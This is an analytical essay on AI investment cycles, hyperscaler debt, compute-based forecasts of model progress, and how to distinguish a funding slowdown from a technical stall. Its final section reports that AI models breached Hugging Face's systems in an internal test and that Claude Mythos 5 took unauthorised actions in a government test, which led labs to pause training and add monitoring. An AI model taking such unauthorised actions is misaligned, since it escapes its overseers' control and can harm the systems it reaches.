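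Investors have already treated Oracle differently. Its shares fell 36% in the first seven months of 2026. Over the preceding year, Alphabet was the only one of the five whose shares beat the S&P 500, a broad index of large US companies. These differences suggest that investors were judging each company's ability to pay and had not turned against AI altogether.

#### Debts and promises

Debt makes a reversal more dangerous because the payments fall due whether or not customers arrive. Yeni Akit reports that four of the companies had about $2.3 trillion in off-balance-sheet equipment orders and lease commitments at the end of June 2026, more than four times as much as a year before. The same report also gives a total of $1.65 trillion for five companies, including those four. The two counts must use different definitions, so the exact size is uncertain. Even the smaller figure exceeds the $1.35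 trillion of debt on the five companies' balance sheets.

Estimates of the future shortfall are just as rough. Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reports an analyst's projection that the four largest companies will invest $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses will generate. That total looks too low, because the four will reach nearly all of it by the end of 2027 if they spend more than $700 billion in 2026 and close to $1 trillion in 2027. They would then need to borrow more than $600 billion, unless their revenue also grows faster than the analyst assumed.

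Suppliers also help finance their own sales, as Broadcom and Google did with their guarantees for Anthropic's chips and data centres. Such guarantees let a young company build sooner, and they are reasonable if the company can pay. But in a downturn, a supplier would lose orders and have to honour its guarantees at the same time, so losses would spread to companies that had looked safe.

Accounting can also make investors too optimistic. As Business Today explains, a chip maker records revenue and profit as soon as it sells its products, while the cloud company that buys them spreads the cost over several years. Profits across the sector therefore rise early in a boom, before anyone knows whether the equipment will earn back its cost.

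#### Whether the wave has turned

These figures clearly show spending rising, and there is still little sign of a fall. TrendForce raised its forecast for spending growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%. Cloud revenue at Microsoft, Google and Amazon grew 38% in a year, to $126 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so these companies have paying customers. The fibre companies of 2000 had no comparable businesses to support them.

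But spending is growing about twice as fast as cloud revenue. According to Yeni Akit, the four largest companies will invest about 85% more in 2026 than in 2025. Spending can be expected to outpace revenue for a while, because data centres must be built before they earn anything. If this continued for several years, each dollar of investment would bring in less, and the companies would depend increasingly on outside funding to cover the difference.

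Observers disagree about what to call this. John Thornhill, a Financial Times columnist, describes a popular distinction in *AI's double bubble trouble* (2025) between a "good" industrial bubble, which leaves useful assets behind, and a "bad" financial one, which doesn't. He thinks both are probably under way. Storm argues in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* that the data-centre boom is a bubble whose end will harm society as well as investors.

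Neither label is enough to show whether premise 4 is true. The history of ships, fibre and railways strongly supports the claim that money for large projects arrives in waves. The claim that investors are too impatient is only half right, because they accept very long waits during a boom and lose patience when they can no longer sell to someone else. A sudden halt in investment is less likely for AI than it was for fibre because of the size of the companies involved, but their free cash flow is shrinking, which gives lenders and shareholders more influence over the pace of investment than they had in 2024.

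### What a boom pays for

A boom might also produce more research than the same investors would fund in calmer times. If so, investment cycles speed up progress before they slow it down, and the slowdown is partly a consequence of the earlier gain.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, looked for this effect among 12,285 US start-ups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2004. Venture capital is money invested in young companies in return for part ownership. The researchers compared start-ups first funded in busy quarters, when investors were funding many others, with those first funded in quiet quarters, and followed both groups until the end of 2010.

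| | First funded in busy periods | First funded in quiet periods |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 32% | 18% |
| Sold shares to the public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value when they did | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents filed within three years of first funding | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Later citations per patent | 8.4 | 5.5 |

Start-ups that were funded in busy periods and survived were worth nearly twice as much as survivors from quiet periods. Other inventors also cited their patents more often, though the patent figures cover only companies that reached the stock market. This suggests that investors in busy periods had not simply become careless, which should have led to more failures and to survivors worth no more than those from quiet periods. When the total value of the companies that went public is averaged over all the start-ups funded, it comes to about $38 million per start-up in busy periods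 and $26 million in quiet ones. The busy-period companies had also raised more money, so these figures don't measure profit.

High share prices could have caused some of the difference, because companies that start in a boom may also go public in one. The researchers therefore compared companies that went public in the same year and adjusted for the level of the stock market. The difference shrank but did not disappear. It also remained when they left out start-ups first funded from 1998 to 2000, at the height of the internet bubble.

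A second possibility is that good ideas attract money. A breakthrough such as the web can create risky opportunities and draw in investors at the same time. To separate the effect of money from the effect of better ideas, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the amounts raised five to eight quarters earlier by buyout funds, which buy established companies. Pension funds and universities often decide how much to invest in private companies as a whole, so when buyout funds raise a lot, venture funds tend to as well. That extra money should have little to do with how promising new technologies are. The effect was even stronger when they considered only this part of the variation in funding, which suggests that plentiful money does lead investors to choose riskier and more inventive companies.

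The method works only if buyout fundraising is unrelated to technology two years later. General optimism about the economy could affect both, so the evidence is good but not conclusive.

The same investors behaved differently at different times, and experienced ones got the largest successes from busy periods. Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan that in hot markets everything that would have been funded anyway still is, "plus new, more radical things". This fits the earlier model of financing risk, in which investors who expect others to pay for the next stage can afford to put a small amount into an unusual idea and see what happens.

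The finding gives some support to the view that the AI boom has made progress come sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic needed billions of dollars before they had much revenue, and cautious investors might have asked for proof that didn't yet exist. But the study compares plentiful money with scarce money and includes no group of start-ups whose investors would stay through a downturn, so it can't show that booms are better than patient investment. Perhaps the same experiments would have gone ahead with steady funding, and fewer would have failed for lack of a second payment.

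Venture investors are also limited in what they will try, even in a boom. In *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, Lerner and Nanda are concerned that this kind of funding suits only a very narrow range of technologies, and that a small number of investors control much of the money. A research idea that needs 15 years or has no obvious product may get nothing in either a boom or a downturn.

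Most of the money in the AI boom of 2026 also differs from the money in the study. Cloud companies are spending it on large quantities of proven equipment, which is closer to the coal plant than to the biofuel refinery. Experiments would benefit mainly through new laboratories and unusual approaches, which receive a small share of the total. By Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's reasoning, these would also be the first to lose funding in a bad market, because nobody can safely promise them money in advance.

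## What a funding cut would do to model progress

Investors became much warier of AI in the autumn of 2026. Seven of the largest US technology companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value in about six weeks, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports that the yield on the cloud company CoreWeave's bonds had risen to almost 18% by 25 November. New loans would therefore be expensive for the company.

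Companies had not yet cut their spending. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts 2026 spending by five technology companies at up to $828 billion. *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon signalled in late October that they would keep investing. Anthropic raised $91 billion from its share sale during the sell-off. But Epoch AI reached its reassuring conclusion about finance in August, before share prices fell.

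How much a loss of funding would slow progress depends on what happens to the money and the machines:

- Spending could stop growing but stay high.
- Spending could fall.
- Leading companies could fail while their data centres pass to new owners.

### A forecast based on computing power

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizon. They started from two trends up to 2025. The time horizon had doubled every seven months, and OpenAI's compute for training and experiments had grown at a steady and nearly equal rate. Their model has two equations:

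Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so A·C is effective compute. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. E is the compute researchers use for experiments, such as training trial models to compare methods. In the second equation, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve.

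If E grows steadily, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Less compute therefore slows progress in two ways, because developers train with less and also discover improvements more slowly. If training and experiments keep their shares of total compute, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would then make the time horizon double every 14 months instead of every seven.

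To check the first equation, the researchers compared Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. Models within each family used the same algorithms and differed only in compute. Ten times the compute gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long, and the relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. It levelled off slightly at the high end, and two families are too few to confirm the equation. The comparison provides no evidence for the second equation, which links experiments to better algorithms.

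Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's own spending forecast to 2030, which The Information had reported, and assumed that growth would then continue at the 2029–2030 rate. They also assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving as it had since 2018. On this projection, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
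|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks at 50% success, if each increase in compute helps less than the last | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins. The last row assumes that the levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen results is real and continues. The delays are long even though the scenario assumes that OpenAI's spending never falls.

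### The assumption behind the delays

The delays are this long because experiment compute is the model's only input to better algorithms. If researchers could keep improving algorithms at the old rate, halving compute growth would reduce growth in the time horizon by only about a quarter, since the only loss would come from slower growth in training compute.

When Whitfill and colleagues included human researchers, the reduction was about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small partly because OpenAI's staff had grown only 1.6-fold a year, too slowly to explain much of the past growth even if people played an important role. AI labour can grow much faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effective research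 labour grew tenfold a year, the same formula would give a reduction of about a quarter. But AI researchers run on chips, so a funding cut would also slow the growth of AI labour.

The evidence from 2026 counts against a fixed link between compute and progress. If the link were fixed, progress could speed up only when compute grew faster, but METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration.

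Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that for AI systems to keep progress accelerating with no growth in human staff or compute, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers had reported a fourfold speed-up from models that scored about 16 points higher than those of early 2025, or about 9% per point. If that is right, progress with staff and compute held constant would continue but gradually slow.

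The fourfold figure is self-reported and probably too high, but the benefit per point seems to be rising. Anthropic's staff later estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold. AI labour may therefore come to offset more of a funding cut than it could in early 2026.

### Experiments, people and AI labour

The remaining disagreement is about how well labour can replace experiments. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if neither is much use without the other.

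Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and 100 units of compute, and produces 100 units of research. Researchers and compute are perfect complements if every experiment needs one of each, and perfect substitutes if an extra researcher can always replace a unit of compute by planning experiments more carefully. A common intermediate assumption is that output equals the square root of the product of researchers and compute. The table shows what the laboratory produces after it loses half its compute.

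| Relationship | Same labour | Twice the labour | Ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect complements | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Intermediate | 71 | 100 | 224 |
| Perfect substitutes | 75 | 125 | 525 |

If AI systems supply ten times the labour, the laboratory more than recovers in the lower two rows. In the top row, the extra labour is useless because there is nothing to run the experiments on.

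Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which row is closest to the truth. They used estimates of wages, staff numbers, and the amount and price of compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute had become much cheaper relative to researchers. The more easily a company can replace researchers with compute, the more it should shift towards compute as the relative price falls. The elasticity of substitution measures the size of this shift. A value above 1 means the two are substitutes, a value below 1 means they are complements, and 0 means they are perfect complements.

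The basic version gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, suggesting that compute and labour were good substitutes. Because experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve, a second version measured how many experiments near the size of a frontier model a company could afford. It gave an elasticity of about zero.

Neither result is reliable, because Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, which keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant throughout the data. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong because of this. The assumed ratio also looks far too low. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and that experiments took the rest.

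Spending shares are another guide to the importance of labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives labour a weight of 0.7 in research generally, because it makes up about 70% of US research and development costs. With that weight, the intermediate formula implies that halving compute reduces research output by 19%. But AI developers spend unusually heavily on chips. Another estimate in Cunningham and colleagues' paper puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training a model, and using that share as the weight raises the loss to 37%. The formula also assumes that enough labour can always make up for lost compute, which is the point in dispute.

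The effect of a funding cut probably varies with the type of research. An AI system can rewrite the code that runs on a chip and test the result quickly, but Cunningham and colleagues note that code already running at 50% of the highest possible efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. New network designs offer more room for improvement but take much more compute to test. A laboratory short of compute might therefore keep up its pace for a while with improvements that take little compute to test, then slow down as these ran out.

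### When spending levels off or falls

A cut in spending on new chips doesn't immediately reduce the available computing power, because existing chips keep working. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, roughly 70% of the computing power is less than a year old.

The table gives a rough calculation of what different cuts would do. It assumes that chips deliver 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, as in the *Meek Models* paper, and that the time horizon grows at the same rate as compute, as it roughly did for OpenAI.

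| Spending on new chips next year | Total computing power after a year | Doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Continues on trend | 3.3 times as much | 7 months |
| Stays flat | 2.0 times as much | 12 months |
| Falls by half | 1.5 times as much | 21 months |
| Falls by 90% | 1.1 times as much | about 7 years |

If spending halved, models would still improve at about a third of the old rate. Only a near-total collapse in spending would bring progress close to a stop. If spending stayed flat for many years, growth in computing power would slow towards 1.4-fold a year, or a doubling every two years.

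The calculation leaves out hardware failures. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) reports that roughly 9% of data-centre chips fail each year. If owners replaced none of the failed chips, a 90% cut would leave almost no growth. But chip makers would probably lower their prices in a slump.

Frontier developers could also take a larger share of existing AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* concludes that most of it probably goes to other uses. If these developers had a third of the total and could outbid everyone else, they could triple their compute once, which is about a year's growth at the old rate.

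A company is likely to take most of a funding cut out of research. Training, research and internal use account for about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending, so if the company had to give up a third of its total compute and still wanted to serve every customer, those uses would lose about half of their compute.

Companies that can afford to keep spending may cut back too. On 14 September 2026, shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell more than 3% while those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026) explains in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* that investors were separating companies that need endless AI spending from those that could profit by spending less.

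Bengio and colleagues describe a sharp fall in investment as "a potential ceiling on capability progress". If investment continues, they expect chip production to allow training runs with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030, ten times what current trends require. Money could therefore become the limit before chip production does. But "ceiling" is too strong a word for most such falls in investment, since the researchers also expect better algorithms to bring further gains.

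Their report includes four OECD scenarios for 2030. In one, progress stalls, and a significant drop in investment is among the possible causes. AI systems in this scenario can do a range of tasks that take people hours, but they still make reliability errors and need a lot of human help. In another, progress slows because investors see lower returns and developers struggle to overcome technical limits. The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible, but the report gives no probabilities for them.

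### When companies fail and their data centres survive

Industry executives expect only seven to ten of the hundreds of neoclouds, companies that rent out AI chips, to survive, according to a report in The Information cited in Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Bounce Overnight After Brutal Week*. If the executives are right, a lot of equipment will change owners.

McNulty describes a $5 billion loan to xAI that lets the lenders take over the Colossus data centre if the company defaults. They could then rent its 200,000 chips to other AI companies until they had recovered their money. The hardware would stay on the market, but McNulty doubts that lenders could run it well. A cluster of that size breaks down constantly, and its value depends on engineers who know its faults, who may have left by then.

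Sites with a power supply can find buyers quickly. In September 2026 Hut 8, a former bitcoin miner that now builds AI data centres, won the bidding for two Texas sites owned by the bankrupt crypto miner Poolin. The Block's *Hut 8 wins bidding for Poolin’s Texas data centers* (2026) reports that Hut 8's offer of $140 million was nearly triple the opening bids. Hut 8 bid when, in its chief executive's words, "everyone wants capacity". In an AI bust, many similar sites would be for sale at once and fewer companies would want them.

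Optimists argue that a bust would leave behind cheap computing capacity. An opinion article in The Indian Express, *The AI bubble has lost its bubble-blower. But don’t grieve just yet*, suggests that idle data centres could run drug discovery, gene sequencing and climate models. Surviving AI developers could also benefit. If chip rents fell by half, a laboratory that lost half its budget could still run the same experiments.

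This benefit would not last as long as it did in earlier busts. Rails that the Penn Central company laid before its bankruptcy in 1970 still carry trains, as CoinGeek's *The AI data center boom* points out. If 9% of the chips in a data centre fail each year and nobody replaces them, 75% still work after three years and 62% after five. By then, a new chip would offer about five times as much compute for the same money. The old ones would be worth running only if their output still covered the cost of electricity and staff.

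Rental prices have fallen at a similar pace. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) reports that the price of renting an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, fell about 57% between late 2023 and October 2025. At that rate, the price would fall to about an eighth of its original level in five years. Feeley concludes that the lasting value is in sites with a power supply and the right to connect to the grid.

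Cheap chips could therefore support research for perhaps three to five years after a bust, whereas demand for fibre laid in the 1990s took nearly a decade to recover, according to CoinGeek.

### The AI winters

AI research has lost much of its funding twice, in periods known as AI winters. Governments paid for most of this research in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1966 a US committee, ALPAC, concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and federal support for it largely ended. From 1969 Congress required military research to have a direct military purpose, which made it harder for the defence research agency DARPA to give AI laboratories open-ended grants. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill reported in 1973 that AI had fallen far short of its promises and that its methods failed on large problems. The British government then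 withdrew support from all but a few university groups.

Some research continued, including work at Stanford on MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics. MYCIN helped inspire the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules collected from human specialists. DARPA's speech programme came closest to the situation in conclusion A. By 1976 Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system could recognise about 1,000 words, roughly the programme's target, but DARPA did not fund a successor. Researchers at IBM kept working on speech with statistical methods, which later became standard.

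The second winter followed a commercial boom. Companies found that expert systems were expensive to update and failed in unexpected situations. In 1987 the market for Lisp machines, computers designed for AI programs, collapsed because cheaper general-purpose machines could do the same work. DARPA cut its AI spending at about the same time. Work on neural networks, the approach behind today's models, continued with modest funding. In 1989 a group at Bell Labs led by Yann LeCun trained a neural network to read handwritten postcodes.

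Both winters began with technical disappointments, so they are weak evidence that a lack of money can stop a method that works. Neural networks are a better example of a sound method that was held back. For years they had few supporters, and computers were too slow to show what they could do. Computers kept improving because businesses and video-game players paid for better chips. AI companies now buy a large share of the most advanced chips, so an AI bust could also slow the hardware progress that helped the field recover last time.

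The largest difference from the earlier AI winters is that AI developers now have far more revenue. If Anthropic's sales stayed at their third-quarter level, and marketing and serving customers took the same share of them as in the first half of 2026, it would have about $45 billion a year for research and other costs without new investors. That is far more than any laboratory had in those winters, but less than half of what Anthropic's five largest computing contracts may cost each year. Developers could also lose some of their revenue in a bust, because start-ups that pay for AI models with venture capital would lose their funding.

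## How to tell slow progress from stalled progress

Suppose investors withdrew from AI in 2027, and the new models of 2028 were hardly better than the old ones. Some people would blame the lack of money, while others would argue that the methods had stopped producing improvements. According to conclusion B, an observer can't tell from the flat curve which explanation is right. But the two explanations lead to different predictions about other measurements, such as whether a model's loss matched its developer's forecast, and outsiders can already see a few of these measurements.

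### Slowdown and stall as hypotheses

Progress has slowed when models are still improving, but at a lower rate than before. It has stalled when inputs keep growing but scores stay flat on a test that still has room to show improvement. A flat score is weak evidence of a stall if the new model was trained with the same compute, data and methods as the last one, or if the best models already answer nearly every question correctly. In the first case there was little reason to expect a better score, and in the second even a much better model couldn't raise the score by much.

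A simple formula separates the two main ways in which progress can slow:

g = k · x

A capability index gains g = kx points each year, where k is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase in effective compute and x is the number of tenfold increases in a year. If effective compute grows tenfold every year and each tenfold increase adds 15 points, the index rises by 15 points a year.

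That rate could fall to 7.5 because each tenfold increase in effective compute now adds only 7.5 points. It could also fall to 7.5 with k still at 15, because effective compute grows only 3.2-fold a year, which is half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. Someone who sees only the index can't tell these cases apart. The difference matters to an investor because a return to tenfold annual growth in compute would restore the old pace only in the second case. In a stall, k has fallen to about zero. But if effective compute isn't growing (x is zero), the index stays flat whatever the value of k, so it can't show whether the method still works.

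Effective compute includes the efficiency of a developer's methods, which researchers usually estimate from results. If they estimated that efficiency from the index, k could never fall, because every disappointing model would count as having used less effective compute. They can avoid this circularity by estimating effective compute from loss and then checking how much the index rises.

### Six explanations for a flat period

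Progress could look flat because the method is exhausted, because developers have too little money, or because they are waiting for data centres they have already paid for. The tests could also be too easy to show further gains, or developers could have deliberately paused training or be keeping stronger models to themselves. The table lists what an observer should expect to see in each case.

| Explanation | Loss compared with the forecast from smaller runs | Growth in training compute | Gain per unit of effective compute | Cost of reaching a fixed score | Gap between internal and public models |
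|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhausted method | Worse, or as forecast but without new abilities | Continues | Falls towards zero | Falls mainly through cheaper chips | Small |
| Too little money | As forecast | Slows, most at the poorest companies | Unchanged | Keeps falling, perhaps more slowly | Little change |
| Construction delays | As forecast | Slows, then jumps when sites open | Unchanged | Keeps falling | Little change |
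| Saturated tests | As forecast | Continues | Falls on old tests but not on harder ones | Keeps falling | Hard to see on old tests |
| Deliberate pause in training | As forecast for runs that finish | Slows although chips are available | Unchanged, apart from the cost of new safeguards | Keeps falling | Shrinks if releases continue |
| Stronger models kept unreleased | As forecast | Continues | Unchanged inside the company | Keeps falling | Grows |
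| Are the data public? | Losses partly, forecasts almost never | Partly, mostly as outside estimates | No | Yes | Rarely |

An exhausted method is the only explanation that should make gains per unit of effective compute disappear on a test where scores can still rise. Outsiders can't calculate these gains, because they would need both the compute and the scores of internal models. Anyone can measure the cost of reaching a fixed score by running a model and adding up the bill, but that cost does little to distinguish the other five explanations from one another.

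A shortage of money, a late data centre and a deliberate pause all reduce the growth in compute, so they look alike on the technical measures, but other evidence can distinguish them. A construction delay should end when the site opens. A shortage of money should show up in borrowing costs, and it should hurt Google, which can fund its own research, much less than companies that depend on outside investors. If progress flattened at the best-funded developers at the same time and about as much as at the poorest, a shortage of money would be a poor explanation.

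This comparison requires figures for individual companies, because a curve of the best available model's score combines results from different companies. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in 2024. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, splits the scores by company and finds that speed-up only in OpenAI's models. The scores of Anthropic's models accelerated by a similar factor in late 2025. nostalgebraist therefore wonders whether Anthropic simply adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later, whereas METR attributes most of the company's acceleration to AI help with research. An industry-wide curve could also hide a stall, because the best score would keep rising if the leading developer stopped improving and a rival overtook it.

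Unreleased models can also change whether progress looks slow or stalled. METR used them to reject the idea that Anthropic had made only a single jump in 2026. dprkay noticed that two of these models had the same dates as public ones and scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent rate. The gap had been much larger earlier in the year. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary on Anthropic, Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June. At Anthropic's older rate of 13.6 points a year, four months of progress equals about 4.5 points.

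### How long an observer has to wait

Even a large slowdown takes time to recognise, because individual models score above or below the trend. Suppose these deviations have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the true rate has fallen from 15 to 7.5 points a year. An observer who fits a straight line to the new scores will get a slope with this standard error:

standard error = 3 / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

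Here tᵢ is the release date of each model in years and t̄ is the average date. The standard error is the typical size of the error in the estimated slope. If three models are released at the start, middle and end of a six-month period, their dates differ from the average by −0.25, 0 and 0.25 years. The squares of these differences add up to 0.125, so the standard error is about 8.5 points a year, which is larger than the rate the observer is trying to measure.

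| Releases | Period | Standard error of the yearly rate | Distance between 7.5 and zero | Chance of clearing two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 months | 8.5 points | 0.9 standard errors | 13% |
| 6 | 12 months | 3.6 points | 2.1 standard errors | 54% |
| 8 | 17 months | 2.3 points | 3.2 standard errors | 89% |

Researchers often disregard differences smaller than about two standard errors. By that standard, an observer would have only a 13% chance of recognising after six months that the models were still improving. The same three scores would give an equally low chance of recognising that progress had slowed, because 7.5 is midway between zero and 15. After a year, the chance of ruling out a stall would still be only about even.

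The wait would be shorter if the observer knew when the slowdown began and the exact level of the trend at that date. A rate of 7.5 points a year would then be 1.4 standard errors from zero after six months of data, and 3.7 after a year. But people usually learn the starting date much later, if at all. A complete stop after very fast progress is easier to detect. If a company improving at 29 points a year, as Anthropic recently was, then stalled, its old and new rates would be 3.4 standard errors apart after six months.

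Investors work on a shorter timetable. Large listed companies usually report earnings every three months, so shareholders see two reports in the six months it takes to collect this nearly useless evidence about the models. The sell-off of autumn 2026 took only about six weeks, and developers in the example release at most one model in that time. Earnings reports measure sales and spending precisely, but an investor who treats two weak quarters as evidence of a technical stall is mostly guessing.

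METR's time horizons are a real example of the wait. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, and noted that progress might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months. Only six models supported that suggestion. *METR Time Horizons*, a later post on the update, reports that newer models confirmed it, with a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Over six months, a horizon grows 3.3-fold at that rate and 1.8-fold if it doubles every seven months, so the ratio between the two is again 1.8. The top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 13 times the bottom, so a single measurement that imprecise could not have distinguished the two trends.

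It is also easy to find changes that aren't there. In *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant suggested checking whether two connected lines fitted the time horizons better than one. Another objected that they always would, because the extra parameter can absorb the error in the last point. Epoch AI avoided this problem by testing each curve on scores not used to fit it. Anyone who announces a stall should likewise forecast the next few models' scores before their release.

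### The reports of November 2024

In November 2024, The Information described doubts inside OpenAI after its unreleased Orion model fell short of expectations in internal tests, according to Time. Reports by Reuters and Bloomberg then suggested that leading companies were getting diminishing returns from larger models.

*Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a summary of the press coverage, reports that Orion performed about as well as GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training. By the end it was better than GPT-4, but the improvement was much smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Google's next Gemini model was improving more slowly than its developers expected, despite more data and compute. Anthropic had postponed Claude 3.5 Opus, which reportedly did not perform well enough for its size and cost. Nearly all of this came from anonymous employees, without the loss measurements, compute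 figures or forecasts that readers would need to check it.

Readers drew much broader conclusions. Gary Marcus, a writer and long-standing critic of scaling, told Time that developers had finally "hit a wall". The founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that more computing power no longer brought the same improvement. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, thought gains from larger models had levelled off. Altman replied, "there is no wall", and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had seen no deviation from the scaling laws. Time pointed out that many of these people had something to gain. Altman and Anthropic needed investors to believe in further progress, while Sutskever's new company had less computing power than its rivals and would benefit if scale mattered less.

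Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, offered two less dramatic explanations. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had seemed to expect a model that could write a PhD thesis, so a good model could still disappoint them. The industry also had not yet built enough computers for another large step. GPT-4 used about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 and came out 33 months later. When Time interviewed Sevilla, GPT-4 was 19 months old, and another hundredfold increase would have needed up to a million chips, while the largest known cluster had about 100,000. An observer could have tested this construction-delay explanation by waiting for larger clusters to open.

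Marcus's conclusion that progress was stuck turned out to be wrong. OpenAI's o1 had already shown that a model could improve a great deal at nearly the same loss, and o3 went further. The best index scores had also begun to rise faster in April 2024, seven months before the reports.

The employees' narrower observation, that larger pretraining runs were disappointing, held up much better. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, with a loss of 0.876, compared with 0.904 for GPT-4o. At an exponent of 0.155, that drop corresponds to 1.2 to 2.1 times the effective compute, depending on whether the irreducible loss is 0, 0.5 or 0.65. At an exponent of 0.05, the range is 1.9 to about 10 times. If OpenAI gave Orion ten times as much effective compute as GPT-4o, most of these combinations imply that the loss fell less than the scaling formula predicts. If it gave Orion twice as much, the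 drop roughly matched the formula. Outsiders don't know Orion's compute or OpenAI's forecast, so they can't tell from the published losses whether the run fell short.

OpenAI's loss then stayed nearly flat until early 2026, when it fell steeply, so pretraining had not reached its limit in 2024. gw attributes the flat period to OpenAI's failure to scale up pretraining. If so, the problem was one company's engineering, which could make a model miss its forecast just as an exhausted method would. A single missed forecast is therefore weak evidence of a stall, especially if competitors are still improving.

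A cautious reader in November 2024 could have concluded that pretraining at OpenAI was disappointing for unknown reasons. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said something close to this at the time. He doubted that a few months were long enough to judge, and noted that very rapid gains could follow a plateau.

### The deliberate delays of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their training on purpose. OpenAI gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. Its models had been involved in a security incident at the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that its forthcoming Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face's systems during an internal test, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training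 following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

Anthropic's summer pause followed two incidents of its own, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. The company wanted time to add real-time monitoring and secure its test environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the later delay and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard before training its next generation of models.

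| Developer | What it delayed | Length | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks | Secure research systems and extend monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | Gather more evidence of safe behaviour |
| Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks in the summer | Improve monitoring and containment |
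| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Protect the model from theft and improve its alignment |

Delays of this length are too short to see in an index. At 29 points a year, two weeks of progress adds about 1 point and six weeks adds 3.3, about as much as the random scatter of one model in the earlier example. OpenAI's pause could not have appeared on its loss curve either, because reinforcement learning doesn't affect pretraining loss.

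METR's figures are a partial check on Anthropic's summer pause. Three internal models whose training ended between July and October, according to The Indian Express, stayed on the steeper trend of 2026. The pause was probably real, but it covered only some training and did not clearly show even in internal scores, and someone who relied on the index alone would have missed it.

The delay to Anthropic's pretraining run will take longer to appear. If the run starts in January 2027 and takes the usual three to four months, the model will still need reinforcement learning and testing, so customers may not get it until the middle of the year. In the meantime, Anthropic can keep improving its existing models. The cause of a gap in mid-2027 would be a decision made in the autumn of 2026.

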